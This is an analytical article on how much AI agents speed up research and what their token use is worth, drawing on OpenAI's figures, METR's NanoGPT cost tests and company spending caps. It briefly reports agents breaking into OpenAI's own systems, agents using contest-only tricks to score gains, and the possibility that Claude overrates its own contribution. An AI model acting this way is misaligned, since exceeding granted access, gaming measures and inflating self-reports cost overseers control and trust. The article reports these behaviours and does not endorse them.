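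Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time on a research project, and agents make it seven times faster. (This is generous, since seven times as much code doesn't mean seven times as much useful code.) The project gets only 1.52 times faster, and the work other than coding grows from 60% to 91% of the project's time. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only 1.67 times faster.

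If agents also double the speed of analyzing results and fixing failed runs, which take another 30% of the original time, the overall speedup rises to 1.97. This modest improvement in a neglected part of the work adds more than making coding instantaneous would. By this reasoning, the agents' help with troubleshooting may matter more to OpenAI's progress than the sevenfold rise in code.

The remaining 30% in this example could be time experiments spend running on chips. More agents can't shorten that unless they find ways to learn the same thing from smaller or fewer experiments, which depends on the research judgment that OpenAI's staff find lacking in agents. OpenAI nevertheless writes that its data are consistent with a broad impression among its staff that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". Speedups of 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times would all fit that description.

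## Do agents do research more cheaply than people?

Agents are often cheaper than people on small, well-defined research jobs, but they lose that advantage as the budget grows. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, let agents spend up to $10,000 each on making a small language model train faster. The best agent's work was cheaper than the estimated price of human work until spending reached about $3,300. Past that point, people would have achieved more for the same money.

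### Cheap or impossible

*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) argues that an agent can usually either do a task for less than a person would cost or can't do it at all. There are relatively few tasks that an agent can do but only at a higher cost than a person. A company's first dollars spent on agents therefore solve many problems, and further spending solves few more. The returns to spending on people diminish more gradually.

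If that is right, even very useful agents needn't cost much in total, because a company soon runs out of jobs they can do. OpenAI's figures seem to conflict with this. The median researcher there used about $50 of tokens a day in April, when Cunningham was writing, and $2,400 by October. Better models may have increased the number of jobs agents can do. But researchers who don't pay for tokens can also keep running agents on jobs that are still too hard, and usage would look the same either way.

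Low prices also matter little if the work isn't good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### How the expenditure horizon works

METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people catch up with an AI agent that has spent the same amount. It applies to optimization problems, in which progress is measured by a single number, such as how long a program takes to run. METR plots how much agents and people each improve that number as they spend more. The agent's curve is steeper at first but then flattens, which lets people catch up.

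In this invented example, people charge $2,500 for each 1% of improvement:

| Budget | Agent's improvement | People's improvement | Human price of the agent's improvement | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.6% | 0.2% | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.9% | 0.4% | $2,250 | $1,250 |
| $2,000 | 1.1% | 0.8% | $2,750 | $750 |
| $3,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% | $3,000 | $0 |

The expenditure horizon is $3,000, but spending that much on the agent would be wasteful, because its second $1,000 buys only 0.2% of improvement, for which people would charge $500. The best of these four budgets is $1,000, with a person taking over after that, which saves $1,250. METR proposes the saving at the best stopping point as an alternative measure of what an agent is worth.

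Two $1,000 runs give less than twice the improvement of one. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks all the apples within its reach, leaving none there for a second run, while people can reach higher. On this view, an agent does worse on a problem that other agents have already worked on, but earlier human work doesn't change how agents compare with people.

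### The test on NanoGPT

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their improvements. The six took 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every recent record. The model's estimates were too low for the six improvements with known hours, so METR scaled them all up, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

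The true cost of the human work may be much higher, because METR left out around 500 hours that one contestant spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. Spreading that time over the contestant's 18 records adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that each of the six improvements took on average.

The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. They worked without human help, with 32 chips for experiments and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the agents' solutions to see which gains were real. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared in the reruns. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. These are the results for the best two:

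| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed improvement | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Horizon if people charge $1,000 per 1% | $120 | $160 |
| Horizon if people charge $2,500 per 1% | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Horizon if people charge $10,000 per 1% | $14,400 | $9,400 |
| Share of the improvement the contest would accept | about 60% | about 50% |

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. At $1,000 per 1%, people overtake the agents almost at once. At $10,000 per 1%, Opus 4.8's horizon is above the $10,000 limit for a run, so that estimate is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have found nothing more after reaching the limit.

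A full run was poor value at METR's main estimate. People would have delivered a 4% improvement for $10,000, compared with Opus 4.8's 1.5%.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the agents' changes and thought about 70% of them were good enough to accept, though these accounted for less than 70% of the speedup. Their favorite was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data. But they described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", such as trying slightly different learning rates (how far a model adjusts at each step of training). GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely of this kind. A few changes were tricks that suited only the contest, such as stopping the training as soon as the model reached the target. People more often made improvements that would help other models too.

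Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because the agents had 32 chips available all the time. Cheaper experiments would let an agent reach its limit sooner, but METR doesn't expect them to change the horizon much. The agent's curve is already nearly flat when people catch up, so the horizon depends mostly on how much the agent can find.

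OpenAI's $7,000 a day covers tokens but not experiments, so it can't be compared directly with these budgets. If experiments make up 70% to 90% of the cost, a $3,300 budget includes $330 to $990 of tokens. A researcher could then spread $7,000 of tokens across 7 to 21 such problems before people became the better buy on each. Spending it all on one problem would go far past that point. Whether agents are cheaper than people may therefore depend more on how many problems a heavy user works on than on the total spent.

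NanoGPT is far smaller than any model OpenAI sells, though some ideas from the contest have spread, including a training method called Muon. A lot of research also has no single score to improve. The estimation method needs fairly steady progress, because people's returns are hard to estimate in a field that advances by rare breakthroughs.

An agent can also look better at research than it is if it remembers published solutions. When METR started some earlier runs from a 2024 record, one model openly copied improvements that contestants published after that record. Starting from March 2026 avoided this, because none of the models showed any knowledge of later records.

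The July results are out of date. METR (2026) judges Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest and on information from Anthropic. The best current agents therefore probably have horizons longer than $3,300. METR still thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

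### How much faster are people with agents?

OpenAI's researchers don't usually leave an agent alone for five days, so the relevant cost is that of a person and agents working together. The obvious test would be to assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it.

METR ran such a trial in early 2025, and experienced software developers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without them. It started a larger trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would tend to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed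 up.

Becker and colleagues also found that they couldn't reliably measure how much time people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once. People at OpenAI now normally work this way, so a similar trial there would have the same problem.

In METR's next design, everyone uses AI but the model varies. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular use). The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

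That is the benefit of a newer model over an older one, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger or smaller. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them down by a fifth, Fable 5 would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

The 3.6 hours saved are worth $540 at METR's $150 an hour, or $1,800 for a researcher who costs $500 an hour. Fable 5 would be the better buy for this job if its extra tokens and experiments cost less than that.

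A 1.8-fold speedup can produce less than 1.8 times as much improvement in a day, because the easy gains run out. Suppose the script takes an hour and people with Opus 4.6 get it down to 30 minutes by the end of the day. People with Fable 5 get there in 4.4 hours, but they might spend the rest of the day getting from 30 minutes to 27.

Evidence from ordinary software work is less favorable to newer models. A US export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable from 12 June until 1 July 2026, and most people who relied on it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had to go back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard treated this as a natural experiment. The switch barely changed how much of the developers' work their projects accepted, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Hua's paper. Five model upgrades in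 2026 also brought no reliable increase, while starting to use a coding agent at all made a much bigger difference.

The two findings can both be true. People in METR's pilot could measure their own progress by running the script, while a software project accepts a change only after someone reviews it. If the reviewers are already busy, a better model makes their queue longer. Some developers may also have put off their hardest jobs until Fable 5 came back, which would hide part of the loss.

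### The pace of progress at Anthropic

Company-wide progress might show an effect that doesn't appear in single tasks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff.

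METR found that Anthropic's scores on AECI, an index that combines results from many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The benchmarks use well-specified tasks, where it is easiest to tell whether a model has succeeded. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's broader estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the increase.

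If progress doubled and AI caused more than half of the increase, AI alone made progress at least 1.5 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, the same reasoning gives about 1.15 times as fast.

But METR had no control group for its assessment and could only compare Anthropic with its own past. More chips, more staff or one unusually good idea could also have raised the pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

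The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. The recent unreleased models make that harder to believe, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings relied on redacted material. Even people who saw the hidden evidence disagreed or were unsure about what it meant, since much of it had several plausible interpretations.

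Faster progress isn't necessarily cheaper. If Anthropic doubled its pace by spending four times as much on research, each improvement would cost twice as much.

### The price of a single discovery

The cost of a single discovery is easy to underestimate. Suppose an agent solves a hard research problem after using $100,000 of tokens, about as much as OpenAI's heavy user got through in two weeks in August.

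For the same money, a lab could hire a person at $150 an hour for about 83 eight-hour days. If experts had already worked on the problem for years, one more person would probably not solve it in that time, so the agent would seem cheap by comparison.

The price of a success leaves out the cost of failures, though. If the lab tried ten such problems at $100,000 each and solved one, that result would have cost $1 million. Companies have much more reason to announce the success than the failures. METR's NanoGPT test avoids much of this problem because it includes what both agents and people spent on ideas that failed. One contestant, for example, spent 25 hours on a record, about 20 of them mostly on failed ideas.

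### Do more tokens keep paying?

Whether OpenAI benefits from using more and more tokens depends partly on how well the agents' labor can replace experiments, which also need chips. With more time, researchers might be able to answer a question through careful analysis or a well-designed small test instead of a large experiment. If they can't, more agents will only produce more ideas that can't be tested until chips are free.

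Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to labor and a lab responds by using 2% more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. Labor and computing are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

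A common formula for output from the two inputs, with equal weights, is:

output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (elasticity − 1) ÷ elasticity

The next table uses it to show how much research output grows if a lab adds labor but no chips:

| Elasticity | Twice the labor | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | 35× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 1.98× |

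If the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips is 2.58, a lab can keep raising its output by adding agents, even without more chips. At 0.5, output can never double, however many agents the lab runs. At zero, extra labor adds nothing unless the lab also gets more chips.

Published estimates fall on both sides. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used data from AI companies on what they spend on staff and on computing. They got 2.58 when they counted raw computing power and −0.10 when they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models. (A negative value makes no sense in this formula, but −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero.)

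The two estimates disagree because they use different prices. In both, labs spent a growing share of their research money on computing and a shrinking share on wages. One estimate uses the price of computing, which fell relative to wages. By that measure, labs must have been replacing labor with computing. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose despite cheaper chips because the largest models grew so fast. By that measure, labs spent a larger share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

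The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. On NanoGPT they can, because a full training run takes less than two minutes. One of METR's interviewees did much of the work on a free chip, and another said "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". At the scale of OpenAI's main models, a lab may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether an idea works. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI nearly leveled off while token use kept rising, which fits the pessimistic estimate but could have other causes.

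*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. Ideally, a lab would randomly vary how much labor and computing power its teams get and compare their progress. This experiment would be expensive, but agents could replace some of the human labor. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

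But managers' answers would have to be very precise. In the table, doubling labor raises output 1.47-fold with good substitutes and 1.33-fold with fairly strong complements, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the labor would work better, because output should rise 4.6-fold in the first case and 1.8-fold in the second, but nobody has managed a team that suddenly grew tenfold with the same chips.

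The speedup also depends on how easily researchers can substitute one kind of work for another. Amdahl's law gave a 1.52-fold speedup when coding takes 40% of a project and becomes seven times faster. It assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, which means an elasticity of substitution of zero. If the elasticity were 0.5, the speedup would be 1.77-fold, because researchers could get some benefit from doing more of the work that had become faster. If it were 2, the speedup would be 3.4-fold.

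*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements. It distinguishes making AI more efficient, so that each chip does more work on tasks agents can already do, from making it more capable, so that a smaller share of tasks can be done only by people. The paper's model leaves out the chips needed for experiments.

Suppose a project needs ten kinds of work in fixed, equal amounts, and agents can do seven of them. If the agents were free and instant, people would have only three kinds left to do and could finish the project 3.3 times as fast. Using more tokens couldn't raise that limit. A model that could do an eighth kind of work would raise it to five times, even if the model cost more per token.

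## How was the figure received, and how does it compare with other companies?

When OpenAI published its figures, many other companies had recently begun to limit their employees' token use. The limits they described in June 2026 mostly work out to $12 to $190 per working day, while OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day in August. Most journalists reported the dollar amounts correctly, but many described them as money spent.

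### Tokenmaxxing

Early in 2026, some companies urged their staff to use as much AI as possible, and a few ranked employees by usage. This led to tokenmaxxing, using as many tokens as possible with little regard for the results.

The best-known case is Meta. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a Meta employee built a dashboard ranking the company's 250 heaviest users. Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and one person used about 280 billion. Employees competed for titles such as "Token Legend", and some kept agents busy for hours just to move up the ranking. The dashboard came down within days, after The Information reported the usage.

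The blogger theahura (2026) writes in *Agentics / Tech Things* that Meta also tied performance reviews to token use, and that a friend there had two agents talk to each other just to use up tokens. One friend's story doesn't show how common this was, but it would be unsurprising if reviews depended on a number that employees could raise so easily.

Amazon closed its leaderboard too. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, warned employees not to use AI just for the sake of using it, according to 凤凰网.

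Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more relaxed about heavy use. On a livestream in June, he said that OpenAI's "token leader" used about 100 billion tokens a month and that, to his embarrassment, someone outside the company used even more. He also acknowledged that cost had become a "huge issue" for customers, according to the same Axios report, *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026).

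A hundred billion tokens a month would cost about $7,200 a day at $2.16 per million, the average price of Peter Steinberger's tokens in May. If that price is about right, OpenAI's heaviest user in June used roughly as much as the 90th-percentile researcher did by mid-August.

Altman's number is hard to reconcile with Steinberger's, because Steinberger's team of three averaged about 201 billion tokens per person in a month. Altman may have left that project out or been speaking loosely.

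### Budgets at other companies

Huang and colleagues talked with more than 50 business customers about their token use. Most of these companies set a hard cap for each employee, but the amounts varied widely. The table converts the amounts to a daily rate, based on 21 working days a month or 250 a year, and adds OpenAI's figures.

| | Amount reported | Per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace and defense manufacturer, cap | $250 a month | $12 |
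| Pharmaceutical company, cap | $500 a month | $24 |
| Uber, cap | $1,500 a month | $71 |
| Workday and Stripe, budget | about $2,000 a month | $95 |
| Cybersecurity company, soft limit for senior staff | $1,600–4,000 a month | $76–190 |
| Meta, average use per employee | at least $50,000 a year | $200 |
| OpenAI, median researcher, August | $600 a day | $600 |
| OpenAI, median researcher, October | $2,400 a day | $2,400 |
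| OpenAI, 90th-percentile user, August | $7,000 a day | $7,000 |
| OpenAI, top tenth, October | $23,000 a day | $23,000 |

OpenAI's median researcher in August would have reached Uber's monthly cap in two and a half days. The 90th-percentile user would have reached it in less than two hours of an eight-hour day. (Uber lets employees ask for more, and approves requests case by case.)

The gap in actual use is even wider, because most employees at these companies don't come close to their caps. But the table compares OpenAI's research organization with whole workforces, which include many people who rarely write code. The dates also differ. In June, when Huang and colleagues published their article, OpenAI's median researcher used about $150 a day, which would have been under the cybersecurity company's highest limit. Most of the gap developed over the next two months.

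The closest comparison for OpenAI's heavy user comes from Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code customers. Huang and colleagues cite its figures as an average of $150 to $250 a month per developer, with 10% of users above $30 a day. Compared with that $30, OpenAI's 90th-percentile user used more than 230 times as much, and its median researcher used 20 times as much. Part of the gap may be due to timing, since Anthropic could have collected its numbers months before August.

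Differences between companies are just as large. In data from Ramp, the median customer spent $136 a year on AI per employee. The customer at the 90th percentile spent about $7,300, and the one at the 99th spent almost $90,000, or $360 per working day. OpenAI's researchers each used an average of at least $940 in tokens a day in August, so the research organization would rank above nearly all of Ramp's customers if it paid list price.

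Some people elsewhere use as much as OpenAI's researchers. Huang and colleagues report that a few people at SemiAnalysis, which has strong reason to follow AI closely, use thousands or even tens of thousands of dollars of tokens a day, while some of their coworkers use hardly any. The firm hasn't set a limit because its top performers use the most tokens.

### How companies save tokens

Caps have changed how people work. At the aerospace manufacturer, some employees used up their $250 in four days. The company turned off Claude Opus 4.8 and fast mode, which it considered unnecessary. A travel company with 1,500 employees made the cheaper Claude Sonnet the default and left Opus as an option. Employees at another company draft ideas in Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, for which the company pays a flat rate, and save their metered tokens for Claude or Codex.

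A large American airline has a more sensible approach. It sets aside part of a project's expected revenue for expenses rather than giving each person an allowance, and tokens come out of the same budget as travel and contractors. Teams therefore have to compare tokens with other things they could buy, which OpenAI's researchers don't have to do.

Some companies had not settled on a policy. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a staff engineer at a financial technology company with about 8,000 people, who said token costs were "off the charts" and managers had called the trend unsustainable without announcing any limits. An engineering director at an infrastructure company said the company checked on its heaviest users but didn't restrict them, because the business cases were working out.

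### Who pays the list price?

When Willison wrote in May 2026 that large companies were paying full API prices for coding agents, the practice was still fairly new. Anthropic had moved its enterprise plan to $20 a month per person plus API prices for usage, a change it dated to November 2025. OpenAI made a similar change for its existing enterprise customers on 23 April 2026. That month, GPT-5.5 came out at twice the price of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 1.4 times the price of Opus 4.6, by Willison's estimate, which accounts for a change in how the model divides text into tokens.

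The comparison with OpenAI is more meaningful because OpenAI valued its researchers' tokens at a price that big customers pay. Another company would therefore need about $600 in cash a day to match the median researcher's token use in August.

Willison thought the stories about runaway bills were overblown. Uber set its 2026 budget in 2025, before coding agents were good enough for heavy use, so it is no surprise that the money ran out early. He also thought that when customers pay a price they find uncomfortably high, it shows the product is worth having.

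One of the headlines Willison criticized was fairer than he first made it look. It said that Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, found AI spending harder to justify. Willison at first quoted only Macdonald's remark that it was hard to link the use of Claude Code to more useful features for customers. Two days later, at another writer's suggestion, he extended the quotation to include Macdonald's remark that without such a link the "trade becomes harder to justify".

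### Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic has published figures on its own use of agents, but they measure different things from OpenAI's figure. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the main one on 17 September. According to The Rundown AI, Claude's share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by how long people would work on it and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the result would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its contribution.

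OpenAI's 46% success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, while Anthropic's 26% covers its AI research and development as a whole, so the higher percentage doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 30 of every 100 hours of work and agents succeeded at 46% of it, agents would complete about 14 hours of work. To reach 26 hours, researchers would have to delegate about 57 hours. Anthropic's measure is a better guide to how much of the research AI does, although its definition of "leading" leaves room for judgment.

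Anthropic has also said it has about 30,000 agents running at once. OpenAI's October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher equals 1.9 agents running around the clock. At that rate, keeping 30,000 agents running day and night would take nearly 16,000 researchers. Anthropic's number may be a peak, it may include agents outside research, or its staff may each run many more agents than OpenAI's do.

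### The September coverage

Business Insider published Tom Carter's report on 7 September, the day after OpenAI's post. Judging by the articles that relayed it, the report led with the heaviest users and explained that the values were estimates at public API prices. That was accurate, but leading with the heaviest users meant the larger number was the one that spread.

Other outlets dropped some of the detail when they repeated the story. *OpenAI 内部 AI 编程开销惊人* (2026), on the Chinese finance site 新浪财经, claims in its headline that someone's usage exceeds a million yuan a month and that "the company reimburses it all". OpenAI's researchers don't pay for tokens, so there is nothing to reimburse. The article correctly explains that the values aren't OpenAI's actual spending. At the article's exchange rate, a person using $7,000 a day would have to do so on at least 22 days of the month to exceed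 a million yuan.

The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) also uses "spend" in its headline, but its text refers to the value of the heaviest users' tokens. It also wrongly attributes a 59% cut in one class of computing to the July security breach. That cut followed OpenAI's separate restrictions on Astra in August.

Fortune's article has the most errors of the longer reports. Besides presenting running time as research output, Kahn wrote that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. OpenAI reported that attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions, but only one team had stopped holding them. Kahn also described the tasks that often needed human help as ones that "took agents between four and eight hours". Those hours are OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need, and an agent might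 finish in 20 minutes. He described the gap between the median and the 90th percentile as one between a typical researcher and the keenest researchers "at other companies", but both figures are for OpenAI.

ITPro called the $7,000 "a price the company appears willing to pay" and did not mention API prices. It then discussed Uber's overspent budget and an order from Accenture, the consulting firm, that staff stop using AI for basic tasks such as turning PDFs into slides. Unlike those companies' bills, OpenAI's figure is the retail value of its own product, which probably cost it less than half as much to provide.

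eWeek left out the dollar figures and concentrated on the 3.1 agent-workdays, which it correctly treated as running time. In The Rundown AI, Mink was the most careful about money and noted that API rates don't reveal what OpenAI pays. Even he later called them "spending figures", which shows how hard the word is to avoid.

### The November coverage

Journalists got a larger figure from OpenAI's second report. The on-page title of Udinmwen's TechRadar article includes the phrase "top researchers rack up $23,000 a day in coding-agent compute bills", while the title used for sharing leads with agents' success at checking training runs. The article's description refers to researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day".

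"Up to" is wrong, because $23,000 is not a maximum. Some researchers must have used more, whether the figure is the least that anyone in the top tenth used or the average for that group. "Compute bills" repeats the mistake from September and also suggests that the amount includes the computing for experiments. The page title also overstates the agents' abilities by giving 46% as the share of "multi-hour" tasks they finish, when the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks was 35%.

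The Rundown AI avoided these problems by reporting the median of $2,400 and noting that it was at list prices. The story was less dramatic, but it would give readers a better idea of what a typical researcher uses.

### Is research being automated?

OpenAI presents the figures as evidence of progress toward AI that improves itself, and much of the press presented them the same way. The figures do show that its researchers delegate far more work to AI agents than they did in January. According to 凤凰网, daily posts in an internal support channel fell by more than half over the same months.

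But running more agents is not the same as automating research. Popular AI objects that the data don't support a threefold increase in the speed of research. In *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*, the investor Tunguz (2026) suggests a simpler explanation for the ratio of about 3.1: a person works one eight-hour shift a day, and a machine can work three. He compares software development to a factory that runs day and night.

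That comparison fits August's ratio well, but not October's. One agent can log at most three agent-workdays in a day, and the average researcher's agents logged 5.7, so people must also have been running more agents at once. Tunguz also makes a common mistake about the money. He describes researchers as "burning up to $2.5m annually", which treats the list price as the actual cost and the 90th percentile as the maximum.

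More output can also create more work for people. The Rundown AI gives the example of the mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model on 6 October. The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The remaining results may be very valuable, but someone has to find the errors, and a lab whose agents produce ten times as many results will need much more checking.

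### Is OpenAI advertising its product?

OpenAI sells coding agents by the token, so it benefits if other companies decide their staff use too few tokens. The news site AInauten welcomed the publication of real numbers but described them as "self reported data from a vendor selling agents". AInauten's suspicion has some basis, because Friar cited the research post while explaining how OpenAI earns more as customers' use grows. Friar also offered OpenAI's own researchers as an example of people who find more work worth doing.

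But OpenAI has reported problems that it could have left out if it only wanted to sell tokens. Its September post covers agents breaking into the company's own systems, a two-week pause in training, and the frequent need for people to step in. In November it published complaints from its researchers about "AI slop".

OpenAI's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt its choice of measures than the numbers themselves, because the company decided which measures to publish and could drop one that stopped looking good. An outside review with access to internal data, like METR's at Anthropic, would help address this.

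### Is it waste?

凤凰网 and ITPro both present OpenAI's figures alongside stories of tokenmaxxing, which invites readers to see them as another example of it. OpenAI's researchers have some of the same incentives, since their tokens are free and unlimited and the chief executive talks publicly about the company's heaviest user. But nothing in the September post suggests that OpenAI sets token targets or uses them in performance reviews, practices that seem to have caused the worst excesses at Meta.

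Huang and colleagues blame the notorious cases of waste on bad incentives and weak oversight, and argue that companies had plenty of worthwhile work for agents to do. They found little sign of such waste at the other companies they spoke to. SemiAnalysis has a stake in how people see AI spending because it sells forecasts of it to investors, but its interviews suggest that Meta was unusual.

Some waste at OpenAI is almost certain, since people rarely limit their use of something free. The amount is harder to determine, but OpenAI could help by publishing the dollar value of tokens used per successful task. If that value rose month after month for tasks of the same kind, the evidence of waste would be much stronger.

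### Who can afford to work this way?

Mink argues that AI labs could build a lasting advantage because they can use their best models before anyone else and run them on a scale that others can't afford. If this produces better models, the advantage grows. OpenAI's researchers were already working with Astra-class models in July, at least six weeks before the company announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so they had extra time to learn which tasks to give it.

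OpenAI had written that trying out an idea with agents costs its staff almost nothing, even if they throw the result away. In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, the developer Pike replies that this is true "if your tokens are free", and that employees of AI labs don't feel the cost that everyone else pays.

A start-up with ten researchers who each used $2,400 of tokens a day, the October median at OpenAI, would pay $6 million at list price over 250 working days. OpenAI would probably spend about $2.4 million to serve the same tokens. A university group with a $500,000 grant could pay for one researcher's tokens at that rate for about ten months if it spent nothing on salaries or experiments.

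Outsiders can narrow the cost gap. OpenAI's August price list offered a 50% discount for slower service, which would cut the start-up's bill to $3 million if its work could wait. A small group can also use flat-rate subscriptions, as Willison did, although these have usage limits.

The price of a given level of performance has also been falling recently, by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, work that took $7,000 of tokens in August 2026 would cost around $550 a year later. A university could then afford work that previously only a lab could do, but the lab would have moved on to better models. On these numbers, outsiders are more likely to be a year or so behind than shut out. That delay matters most in AI research, where a lab can use the year to build the next model.

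Mink acknowledges that OpenAI's post doesn't compare the company with its rivals or measure how fast any lead is growing. A large token budget helps only if the work it pays for is useful, so a start-up with a good idea and $600 a day may learn more than a heavy user with $7,000.
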